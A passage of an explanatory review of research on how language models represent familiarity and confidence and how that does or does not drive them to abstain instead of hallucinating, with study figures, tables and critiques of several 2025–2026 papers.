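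The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before post-training had taught it to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal the base model already had. This may be why models with similar gaps in their knowledge abstain at such different rates.

The same features also affect recall. Certain attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, carry facts from the name to the end of the question. They attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and steering a known name with the "unknown" feature weakened that attention. If a model wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar, it may have more trouble recalling facts about it and be more likely to refuse to answer.

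Signals other than recognition are also relevant. In an older Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions the model had answered rather than declined. In ordinary text, the feature was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The model's activations evidently contained some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but this hadn't led the model to decline those questions.

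Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A "can't answer" circuit is on by default, and features for known names switch it off. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activates those features, so the model answers a question about him, but it declines one about Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently claimed that Batkin played chess.

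The same thing can happen without any intervention. If the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, the name may still switch off the refusal, and the model then makes up an answer. If so, hallucinations should be especially common for names that are just familiar enough to recognize. Anthropic cautions, however, that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

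### A graded signal in Polish-adapted models

To test whether familiarity comes in degrees, Brzezinka collected the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities across ten popularity deciles, and added 240 invented names of similar token length. Brzezinka then gave twelve models a one-sentence question in Polish about who or what each name referred to. The models came from four families: Bielik, which is Polish; PLLuM, which consists of existing models trained further on Polish text; and Gemma-4 and Qwen3, which are multilingual.

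For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe at the last token of the question to separate names in the top three deciles from invented ones, then checked whether the probe's score rose with page views among the real names. The average rank correlation was 0.28 to 0.57 in the seven Polish-adapted models and never above 0.11 in the other five.

The probe's examples of familiar names were all famous, which builds in some connection with fame. But the probe was built the same way for every model, so its design can't explain the difference between families. Further training on Polish text probably can explain it. The correlation was 0.10 for Mistral NeMo and 0.28 for PLLuM-12B, which is based on it. It was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for its PLLuM version. Model size had no consistent effect. The correlation grew from 0.35 in the smallest Bielik to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near zero in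 Qwen3 from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Evidence from only four families is suggestive rather than conclusive.

Despite the low correlations, Gemma-4 and Qwen3 could still show a clearly graded signal on names that are more familiar to them. Many people whom Polish readers often look up may be unfamiliar to these models, so a probe trained to label them all as familiar might learn only to tell real names from invented ones.

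The table compares the largest model from each family. Accuracy is for the most popular decile, and for Gemma-4 it includes only the questions the model answered.

| | Correlation of score with page views | AUROC, real vs invented | Right, top decile | Declined, real names | Declined, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.57 | 0.93 | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.28 | 0.90 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
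| Gemma-4-12B | 0.09 | 0.87 | 25% | 44% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.11 | 0.86 | 16% | 0% | 0% |

Spelling may account for part of the ability to spot invented names. A simple classifier given only the letters of each name reached an AUROC of 0.79.

Bielik-11B's accuracy rose steadily from 6% in the bottom decile to 68% in the top one. A logistic curve through those two points would have a transition width of about eleven deciles, which is wider than the whole scale. The model's familiarity score rose over the same range and still helped predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and subject type. The score separated subjects that Bielik mostly got right from those it mostly got wrong with an AUROC of 0.76. Comparing five sampled answers for consistency gave 0.81, but that requires the model to answer first.

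It is less clear that the probe is better than page views for deciding when to answer. Brzezinka writes that it is for Bielik-11B, but reports average error rates of 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views, which would make the probe worse.

### A signal that three models never act on

Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B each gave 1,600 answers and never refused, even when the name was invented. Bielik had the most finely graded familiarity signal, but it still answered every question in the bottom decile, and about 94% of those answers were wrong.

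Gemma-4-12B, by contrast, refused often even though its familiarity signal hardly varied with fame. Its refusal rate was far higher for people than for cities, which Brzezinka attributes to a policy of caution about biographies, in addition to whatever the model knows. We therefore can't infer the shape of a model's abstention curve from the shape of its familiarity signal, since nothing connected the two in three of these models.

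The prompt called for a one-sentence answer and didn't mention the option of declining. If it had, the three models might well have abstained sometimes.

### Steering Gemma-4's refusals

Brzezinka used Gemma-4-12B for the steering experiment because it was the only model that gave refusals that steering might change. The experiment used an earlier, smaller set of athletes: 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented. The familiarity direction was the average activation at layer 30 for the well-known athletes minus the average for the other two groups.

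| | No steering | Towards familiar (α = 8) | Towards unfamiliar (α = −24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% declined | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% declined | 0% | not listed |
| Invented | 64% declined | 0% | not listed |

Without steering, the model declined 73% of questions about the obscure and invented athletes combined. Steering towards "familiar" reduced this to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented athletes.

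The study expresses α in units of the typical size of one activation. Each token has 3,840 activations, so an α of −24 adds a vector about 39% as large as the token's full activation vector, and an α of 8 adds one about 13% as large. These vectors are much smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues added, although this experiment added them at every token rather than at a few. Random vectors of the same size never produced a refusal in Polish and often turned the output into nonsense.

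The refusal rate changed steadily with α, but this could happen without a gradual boundary if the model switched abruptly at a different value of α for each of the 42 athletes. In the main runs, the model always chose its most probable next token, so at each value of α it either answered a given question or declined it.

The rates are also imprecise because each group had only 42 athletes. The 95% interval for the 24% figure runs from 14% to 39%. Brzezinka built the direction from the same athletes used to test it, which could exaggerate the effect. A check on held-out athletes partly addresses this, since a direction built without them separated familiar from unfamiliar names about equally well, but the check didn't include steering.

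The experiment also intervened while the model was writing its answer, so it doesn't show that the decision normally depends on the signal at the end of the question. Testing that would mean steering only at the last token of the question, using new names.

At layer 44, Brzezinka found a direction that separated the questions about obscure and invented athletes that the model declined from those it answered. This direction was quite different from the familiarity direction. Steering away from refusal along it reduced refusals in those groups from 73% to 36%, but steering towards refusal had no effect on the well-known athletes. One plausible reading is that the middle layers represent how familiar a name is and later layers turn that into a decision about whether to answer.

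### Wrong answers that look like recall

A model may be familiar with a name without knowing the fact in question. Barack Obama is strongly associated with Chicago, so a model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an associated hallucination, because a real association with the subject produces the wrong answer. In an unassociated hallucination, the answer depends little on the subject, as when a model that knows nothing about a person names a city that would be plausible for almost anybody.

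The team sorted errors into these groups by blocking the flow of attention from the subject's name and measuring how much the probabilities for the next word changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of 12,293 completions by Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

The mix changed a great deal with popularity:

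| Subject's page views | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. They are also much harder to detect. A probe at the last token separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. Using the probability the model gave its answer, the AUROC was 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49, no better than chance, for associated ones.

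Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. The sorting method partly guarantees this result, because it classifies an error as associated if the error depends on the subject as strongly as a typical correct answer does. But other measurements are consistent with the conclusion. Activations for the subject's name were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, and somewhat smaller for unassociated errors.

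For unassociated errors, a probe on the subject's name reached an AUROC of 0.91, but page views alone reached 0.87. Much of what the probe detects could therefore be how famous the subject is.

The difference between the two kinds of error also limits how well a model can be trained to decline questions. The team trained Llama 3 8B to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those with unassociated errors, only 28% of those with associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had got right before training. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

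If we assume these rates are the same at every level of popularity, we can roughly estimate the retrained model's abstention curve. From the least to the most popular subjects, accuracy before retraining rises from 5% to 52%, while the share of questions the retrained model declines falls from about 79% to 47%. The share it answers wrongly hardly changes, from about 18% to 16%. But nearly all the errors on the least popular subjects are unassociated, while most of those on popular subjects are associated. Training the model to recognize unfamiliar subjects would do little to reduce associated errors.

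### Confidence in popular answers

The popularity of the answer matters as well as that of the subject. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and the association between subject and answer by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both.

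In 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's errors, depending on the question type, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one. The paper presents this as a tendency to choose familiar names, but we would expect about 50% if wrong answers came from the same pool as right ones. The pattern also varies by topic. ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces had pages in a median of 186 languages, compared with 75 for the right ones. Only 13% of the wrong birthplaces were distinct, so ChatGPT apparently kept naming the same large cities. For films, the wrong directors had pages in a median of 5 languages, compared with 21 for the right ones.

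The evidence on confidence is stronger. Ni and colleagues defined confidence as the average probability a model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence rose with the number of articles that mention both the subject and the answer. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 after controlling for the other popularity measures. A model might, for example, confidently name a film's producer as its director. The answer's own popularity had a weaker and less consistent effect. For players' birthplaces, the correlation with shared articles disappeared, perhaps because few articles mention both the player and the city.

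Some of the effect may come from how the study measures confidence. Once a model has written the first part of a famous name, the rest is easy to predict, which raises the average token probability even if the model was unsure whom to name. Using only the probability of the first token that distinguishes the candidates would reduce this problem.

The correlation between association and confidence in wrong answers was no weaker in larger Qwen2.5 models than in the smallest. For models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, it was about 0.20, 0.22 and 0.23 for films, and 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24 for songs. Larger models make fewer errors, but they still tend to be more confident in errors that involve a strong association.

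Even so, right answers usually had much stronger associations than wrong ones. When Ni and colleagues combined a model's confidence with the article counts, the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.84 to 0.88, so the counts contain information that the model's confidence does not. All these results are correlations, and nobody varied the training text to test whether popularity itself causes the overconfidence.

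### Falling back on a vaguer answer

A model that lacks a fact could give a less specific answer instead of inventing the fact or saying "I don't know". If it can't recall that the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in Victoria, it could say that he was born in Australia. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, named this move after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as a conversation needs but say only what they have grounds to believe.

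They tested whether the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, do anything similar. Pythia's training text is public, so they could check how often names occurred in it. Across question types, the median count in the samples ranged from 112 to 1,989 for real names and from 0 to 2 for invented ones.

A probe at the end of the name distinguished real names from invented ones, with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. Another probe, just before the answer, predicted whether the model was about to write something specific, such as a named city, or something general. The model therefore contained both kinds of information but didn't combine them, and it overwhelmingly gave specific answers even about invented people.

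The models might have given specific answers only because they had started on one and couldn't switch partway through. To test this, Srinivas and colleagues supplied complete answers and compared the probabilities the models assigned to them. The smallest models assigned higher probability to true general answers than to false specific ones. The larger models favored the false specific answers, and more background about the subject strengthened this effect. Larger models had a clearer internal signal that a name was unfamiliar, yet they were less likely to give a vague answer.

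The experiment tested only pretrained models, none of which had been trained to hold a conversation. An encyclopedia sentence that begins "Allan Peiper was born in" nearly always continues with a named place, and hardly ever with "his hometown", one of the general answers in the test. A model could assign probabilities like these simply because it has learned how people write. Post-training could teach it to use the familiarity signal to choose a vaguer answer, as it seems to have done for refusals in Gemma 2.

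## How confidence becomes a decision to answer or abstain

Bielik-11B's familiarity signal never led it to decline a question, so a model also needs a rule for using such signals to decide whether to answer. If a model followed the ideal scoring rule exactly, its abstention rate would drop from 100% to 0% once its confidence reached a certain level.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested how closely real models follow this rule. They first measured a model's confidence without letting it decline to answer, then let it decline and checked whether the earlier confidence predicted its choices. In a third phase they altered the model's activations, and in a fourth they told it which confidence threshold to use.

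### Confidence without a way out

The team made SimpleQA questions multiple-choice by having Gemma 3 12B write three wrong options for each: one similar to the right answer, one less similar and one unrelated. For a question asking who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the options were three scientists and "Golden Gate". The main experiments used 1,000 of these questions.

In Phase 1, the model had to pick one of the four options, and the team used the probability it assigned to that option as its confidence. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were much too high, so the team divided the scores used to compute them by 4.1, a value fitted on 1,000 separate questions. This makes confidence better match accuracy without changing which option the model picks.

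GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.746 on the 1,000 test questions. The 0.90 reported in the main text comes from the separate calibration questions.

### A soft switch

In Phase 2, the team asked the same questions with a fifth option, for abstaining. They fitted a logistic function to the choices, which in its simplest form is

chance of abstaining = logistic((T − c)/τ),

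where c is the confidence from Phase 1. T is the implicit threshold, the confidence at which the model declines half the time. The policy temperature, τ, measures how soft the switch is, and is unrelated to the temperature used for sampling answers. When confidence is one policy temperature below the threshold, the model declines 73% of the time, and when it is one above, 27%. A value near zero would give the ideal single-point drop.

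For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues report a threshold of about 77% and a policy temperature of about 20 points. The temperature is the inverse of the size of the fitted coefficient on confidence, −4.87, and 1/4.87 is about 0.205. The transition width is 4.4 times the temperature, so confidence would have to rise by about 90 points for abstention to fall from 90% to 10%. Confidence can vary by only 75 points, because the most probable of four options has a probability of at least 25%. With the threshold at 77%, GPT-4o would still abstain on about a quarter of the questions on which its confidence is 100%, according to the fitted curve.

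| | GPT-4o | Qwen 80B | DeepSeek 671B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right when forced to answer | 64% | 66% | 68% | 55% |
| Declined when free to | 57% | 44% | 82% | 27% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 69% | 71% | 77% | 57% |
| Implicit threshold | 77% | 68% | 74% | 38% |
| Policy temperature (points) | 20 | 22 | 18 | 18 |

(The third row is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers. The paper prints slightly higher figures for Qwen and Gemma, which don't match those shares.)

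All four models switch from answering to abstaining about equally gradually, but the confidence threshold at which they switch varies a great deal. The team also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but it declined only 4% of the questions, too few to analyse. The finding that confidence predicts abstention therefore applies to models that abstain reasonably often.

Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions far better than difficulty did. The team measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o got a question right over 20 runs with the options in different orders. They then fitted a statistical model to predict abstention from confidence, difficulty, features of the question's wording and how closely Wikipedia text matched the question. The standardized effect of confidence was about ten times that of any other predictor, but confidence still left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. Confidence alone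 scored 0.11 and difficulty alone 0.02, on a scale where 0 is no better than knowing only the overall abstention rate and 1 is perfect prediction.

The team had GPT-4o always choose its most probable next token, so it should normally make the same decision each time it sees the same question. The gradual shift from answering to abstaining must therefore come mostly from differences between questions that the confidence measure misses, rather than from chance. As with a noisy difficulty scale, a strict threshold on some other internal quantity would look just as gradual when plotted against measured confidence.

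Gemma's activations support this reading. The team recorded them just before the forced answer, when Gemma had no option to abstain. Even after controlling for both of the study's confidence measures (the other is a rating in words, described below), the activations predicted Gemma's later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77. They therefore contain information that the confidence measures miss, though the team couldn't identify it. This makes the 90-point width an upper limit on how gradual the real decision is.

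### What the threshold reflects

The 77% threshold for GPT-4o is doubtful. The paper also gives coefficients for a fit that uses confidence alone, which put the threshold at 56% (2.746/4.871). Neither number fits the rest of the data well. GPT-4o's calibration error on the test questions is 3.7 points, so its average confidence must be within 3.7 points of its 63.7% accuracy. With an average in that range, declining 56.6% of the questions implies a threshold between 65% and 74%.

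The wording of the prompt matters more. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, an instruction to choose option 5 if the model saw no clearly correct answer, and the line "It's better to be safe than sorry." Every question had a correct answer, but the warning gave the model a reason to decline unrelated to gaps in its knowledge. The printed example also misnames Michio Sugeno, the prizewinner, as "Michael Sugeno". If the test contained the same error, a model that knew the answer could reasonably have rejected all four options.

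The threshold therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. A 77% threshold would be best if a wrong answer lost about 3.3 points, and Gemma's 38% if it lost about 0.6, but the team gave all the models the same instructions and mentioned no penalty. Phase 2 had no run without the false warning, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4o's caution the warning caused.

### Many abstentions, few errors avoided

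GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Assuming it would have given the same answers in both phases, it declined 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right, which is only a little better than declining at random.

GPT-4o could have done much better by declining the questions on which it was least confident. If its confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.746 implies that declining the 56.6% of questions with the lowest confidence would have left about 82% of the remaining answers right. With the AUROC of 0.90 quoted in the main text, the figure would have been about 94%. GPT-4o's decisions evidently used only part of the information in its answer probabilities.

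### Steering confidence in Gemma

Phase 2 shows a correlation, so in Phase 3 the team intervened on Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it had the option to abstain. For half, the probability of its best answer was much higher than the probability of abstaining, and for the other half the two were close. The team used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a "high confidence" direction, which they added to or subtracted from Gemma's activations while it answered 500 other questions.

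Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. The added vectors were at most 6% as large as the activations, compared with 13% and 39% in Brzezinka's experiment on familiarity. Steering had much less effect on how well Gemma chose which questions to answer. Its accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as the share it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%.

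The team then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They attribute 67% of the steering effect to probability shifting from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned a given confidence into a decision. A direct effect, outside both routes, was 39% as large as the total effect. These shares total more than 100% because effects in a logistic model don't simply add, so they are only a rough guide.

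The larger share also results partly from how the analysis works. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than every answer. The analysis treated the change in the gap between those same probabilities as an intermediate step, but that change almost defines the outcome. The steering direction has a similar problem, because the questions used to build it differed in how attractive abstaining was as well as in confidence. The experiment is convincing evidence that a small change inside the model can move its abstention rate by 60 percentage points, but weaker evidence that the model first forms a confidence estimate and then compares it with a threshold.

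A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), offers a cleaner test. It used a direction related to stated confidence, taken from activations recorded before the model, Gemma 4 31B, had been told anything about abstaining. Steering along this direction still changed how often the model later abstained.

### Telling a model which threshold to use

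In Phase 4, the team named a threshold. The prompt asked the model to rate privately how likely its answer was to be right, to give the answer if this was above T%, and otherwise to choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for help. T ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The team again fitted a logistic function, in which a model with confidence c declines half the time when the instructed threshold is

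scale × c + shift.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1, a shift of 0 and a policy temperature of 0.

| | GPT-4o | Qwen 80B | DeepSeek 671B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1.80 | 1.49 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| Shift (points) | −97.6 | −52.3 | −8.5 | +1.0 |
| Policy temperature (points) | 31 | 29 | 39 | 17 |
| Instructed threshold at which it declines half, at 80% confidence | 46% | 67% | 76% | 54% |

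All four models declined more often as the instructed confidence threshold rose, but none followed it closely. When GPT-4o is 80% confident, the fitted rule predicts that it declines 18% of the time at a threshold of 0% and 85% of the time at a threshold of 100%. If it followed the instructions exactly, those rates would be 0% and 100%. When it is 50% confident, it declines more than half the time even when told to answer if it is more than 0% confident.

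Kumaran and colleagues describe DeepSeek as essentially well calibrated because its scale is near 1. The midpoint of its shift from abstaining to answering is in about the right place, but it shifts more gradually than the other three models. At 80% confidence, it still answers about a third of the time when told to answer only above 100%.

Gemma switches most sharply from answering to abstaining, but the team chose its prompt to produce that switch. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma declined less than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline everything at a threshold of 100%. With 13 of the 20, Gemma declined more than 80% of the questions at that threshold, so the result doesn't depend on a single wording. Still, a model that appears to ignore a threshold under one phrasing can respond strongly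 to it under another. Moon's finding that small open models hardly react to a stated threshold may also depend on wording.

Stricter thresholds also made GPT-4o's answers more accurate, but only by about 1.1 points for every ten-point rise in the threshold. If its confidence were perfectly calibrated and it followed the instruction, at least 90% of its answers at a 90% threshold would be right.

The paper argues that the instruction changes only the decision and leaves the underlying confidence mostly unchanged, because Phase 1 confidence predicts abstention at every threshold. This doesn't quite follow, since the team measured Phase 1 confidence before giving any threshold, so the instruction couldn't have changed it. The answer probabilities in Phase 4 did depend on the instruction, which is why the team chose not to use them to measure confidence.

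### What models report about their confidence

Kumaran and colleagues also measured confidence by showing each model its Phase 1 answer and asking it to rate the answer's chance of being correct on a ten-class scale, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the answer probabilities. Yet they helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for the probabilities. For Gemma and Qwen, the ratings predicted abstention better than the probabilities did.

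This may help explain why GPT-4o's abstentions removed so few errors. Its decisions partly follow a self-assessment that is only slightly related to whether the answer is right.

Kumaran's follow-up tested the idea on newer models, including Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-oss-120B. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence on a ten-class scale. It later saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". In the four models tested without reasoning, the rating predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC typically 0.13 higher. For the answer probabilities, the difference was typically only 0.02. The ratings showed the same pattern in four reasoning models.

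A model that applied a threshold to its stated confidence would produce this gap even if that confidence were only a noisy estimate of whether its answer was right. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that the answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would answer or abstain, but it predicted correctness at close to chance. Stated confidence therefore seems to include something like a readiness to stand by an answer, separate from the evidence for it.

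The newer models' abstentions weren't well targeted either. On the SimpleQA questions and a harder multiple-choice test, MMLU-Pro, the four models without reasoning abstained more often on questions they would have got wrong than on ones they would have got right in every case, but by only 3 to 22 percentage points. The study replicates the link between confidence and abstention, but its main measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't show whether newer models have higher or lower thresholds than GPT-4o.

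### Paying a model to say "I don't know"

Users rarely state a confidence threshold, but they can say how they weigh errors against abstentions. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open-ended factual questions from PopQA by stating a payoff for each outcome in the prompt. Nothing depended on the points, and the model was not trained on them. The model could answer or say "I don't know", but if it declined, it had to add its best guess. These guesses show which declined questions it would have got right, but requiring them may also encourage abstention, since the model gets to give an answer anyway.

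If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β and an abstention earns γ, answering pays when the chance of being right is above

(β + γ)/(1 + β).

With a penalty of 1, increasing the payoff for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 raises this break-even point from 60% to 90%. The table shows how GPT-5 mini responded.

| Payoff for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Answered | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
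|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 50% (if it earns 0) | 85% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 69% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 69% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 65% | 40% |

Mentioning a reward for abstaining reduced the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered by 16 percentage points, and quadrupling the reward reduced it by only 4 more. When the payoff made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, 40% of the model's answers were still wrong. It seems to have treated the payoff mainly as a hint that abstaining was welcome, without working out how confident it needed to be to answer.

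Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to over 99%, but GPT-5 mini declined about 48% of the questions it would have got wrong under either penalty. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, it should never have answered. It declined 78% of the questions it would have got wrong, but answered 68% of those it would have got right.

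*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and eight other models on harder material, drawn from Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level problems), GPQA Diamond and a collection of school maths problems. Abstaining earned nothing, and the penalty for an error ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the ideal confidence threshold for answering ran from 9% to 99%. Abstention rates again hardly changed with the penalty, and telling the models to use their confidence in deciding made almost no difference.

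The team then replaced the models' own decisions about whether to answer by applying the ideal threshold to their stated confidence afterwards. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the models have useful confidence but don't act on it. However, all ten still scored below zero, the score for declining every question, so much of the improvement could come from answering less often.

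Simply allowing models to abstain can reduce how often they answer more than any of these payoffs. Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know, without mentioning payoffs or asking for a confidence rating. The share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 29%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70%, while Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

Asking GPT-5 mini for a numerical confidence rating made it answer more often. The full I-CALM prompt combines a request for this rating with payoffs and five general principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." With the full prompt, the model answered 56% of the questions. With the rating request removed, it answered 25%.

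### Moving the threshold or improving the signal

A prompt can reduce errors by making a model answer less often or by helping it choose better which questions to decline. Zong and colleagues try to distinguish these effects with a score equal to the share of would-be errors the model declines minus the share of would-be right answers it declines. For GPT-5 mini, the score is 0.21 when the prompt gives payoffs only for right and wrong answers, 0.38 when it adds a payoff for abstaining, and 0.44 when it also includes the five principles. They conclude that abstention becomes better targeted with each addition.

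But the score also changes when only the threshold moves. It is zero for a model that answers everything or declines everything, and highest somewhere in between. A fairer comparison uses the AUROC that would produce each pair of rates, again assuming equally wide bell curves for right and wrong answers.

| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Answered | Would-be errors declined | Would-be right answers declined | Implied AUROC |
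|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs for right and wrong answers only | 85% | 25% | 4% | 0.79 |
| With 0.4 for abstaining | 69% | 48% | 10% | 0.81 |
| With the five principles as well | 56% | 64% | 19% | 0.81 |
| Permission to abstain only | 29% | 88% | 53% | 0.78 |

GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 85% to 29%, while its implied AUROC hardly changed. The prompts mostly moved its threshold for answering and left its confidence signal about as good as before. Its underlying knowledge didn't improve either. When its best guesses were counted, it got about 55% of the questions wrong with or without the principles.

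A comparison with a simple external rule supports the same conclusion. Zong and colleagues asked for confidence ratings without payoffs or principles, then kept the highest-rated answers until coverage matched that of the full I-CALM prompt. For GPT-5 mini, 32% of the answers kept by this rule were wrong, compared with 36% under I-CALM. For Gemini, the error rates were almost equal, at 33% under the rule and 32% under I-CALM. Only Llama 3 8B clearly did better with I-CALM, with an error rate of 52% compared with 57% under the rule. The paper's headline result, a 28.7% average improvement in the targeting score over this rule, averages a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini.

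Llama's result suggests that a prompt can sometimes help a model better choose which questions to decline. The result may also reflect poor confidence ratings in the comparison, since such a small model's ratings may not reliably reflect what it knows.

Moving the threshold also affects rare facts differently from common ones. Zong and colleagues compared PopQA questions whose answers were in the most-viewed third with those whose answers were in the least-viewed third. On the common facts, adding the five principles made GPT-5 mini decline a further 13% of the questions it would have answered wrongly, but also 9% of those it would have answered correctly. On the rare facts, these figures were 17% and 13%. The prompt made the model more cautious about rare facts without giving it a clear way to tell which ones it knew.

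If prompts mainly move the threshold, improving the signal probably requires training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that rewards a model for giving calibrated probabilities of being right and for abstaining when those probabilities fall below a risk threshold chosen by the user. The model can also flag individual claims as uncertain instead of withholding the whole response. With this training, a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed frontier models at limiting hallucinations.

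## Whether abstention rises where accuracy falls, and what model size changes

A model that declines questions when its confidence is low should decline more often as questions get harder, since confidence tends to fall along with accuracy. A 2024 study in *Nature* found very little of this increase across five kinds of task.

### Avoidance on hard questions, 2020 to 2023

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and reworking text such as a conference timetable.

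Each task had its own measure of difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum, the number of letters in an anagram or the obscurity of a city. To put these on one scale, the team surveyed people about how hard the questions looked, then used a logistic function to turn each measure into a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and finding the largest city within 39 km of Akil scores almost 100.

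The team sorted responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose in almost every case, but in most cases avoidance barely rose, so wrong answers replaced correct ones. The last three GPT models avoided slightly more of the harder anagrams, city questions and science questions, and a few LLaMA models showed a similar weak trend. In some other cases avoidance rose at first and then levelled off. GPT-4 hardly avoided any questions. In a second survey, participants often accepted wrong answers to questions they could see were hard.

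The label "avoidant" covers abstention but also output that doesn't answer the question. Models straight out of pretraining produce a lot of such output, so part of the drop in avoidance after post-training came from models learning to respond to the question. Zhou and colleagues found more real admissions of ignorance after post-training, but the increase was inconsistent and too small to offset the overall drop. The flat curves of the later GPT models are harder to explain this way. However, the example questions in the paper don't mention the option of declining, and permission to decline can change a model's abstention rate greatly, as it did for GPT-5 mini.

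The study also measured how often models gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on questions they didn't get right. This is essentially what AA-Omniscience calls the hallucination rate. The rate rose with training compute. Larger models answered more questions correctly but abstained on a smaller share of the rest.

These models date from 2020 to 2023. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and hand-picked failures can't show how often a model declines to answer at each level of difficulty.

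### Recognition and refusal over a range of fame

Li and Shi (2026) measured both quantities on 36 more recent models in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. They asked each model what it knew about a person or thing and told it to respond "unknown" if it didn't recognize the name. Another model judged each response, counting it as recognition only if it contained at least one specific, correct fact that the tested model could neither have guessed nor copied from the question.

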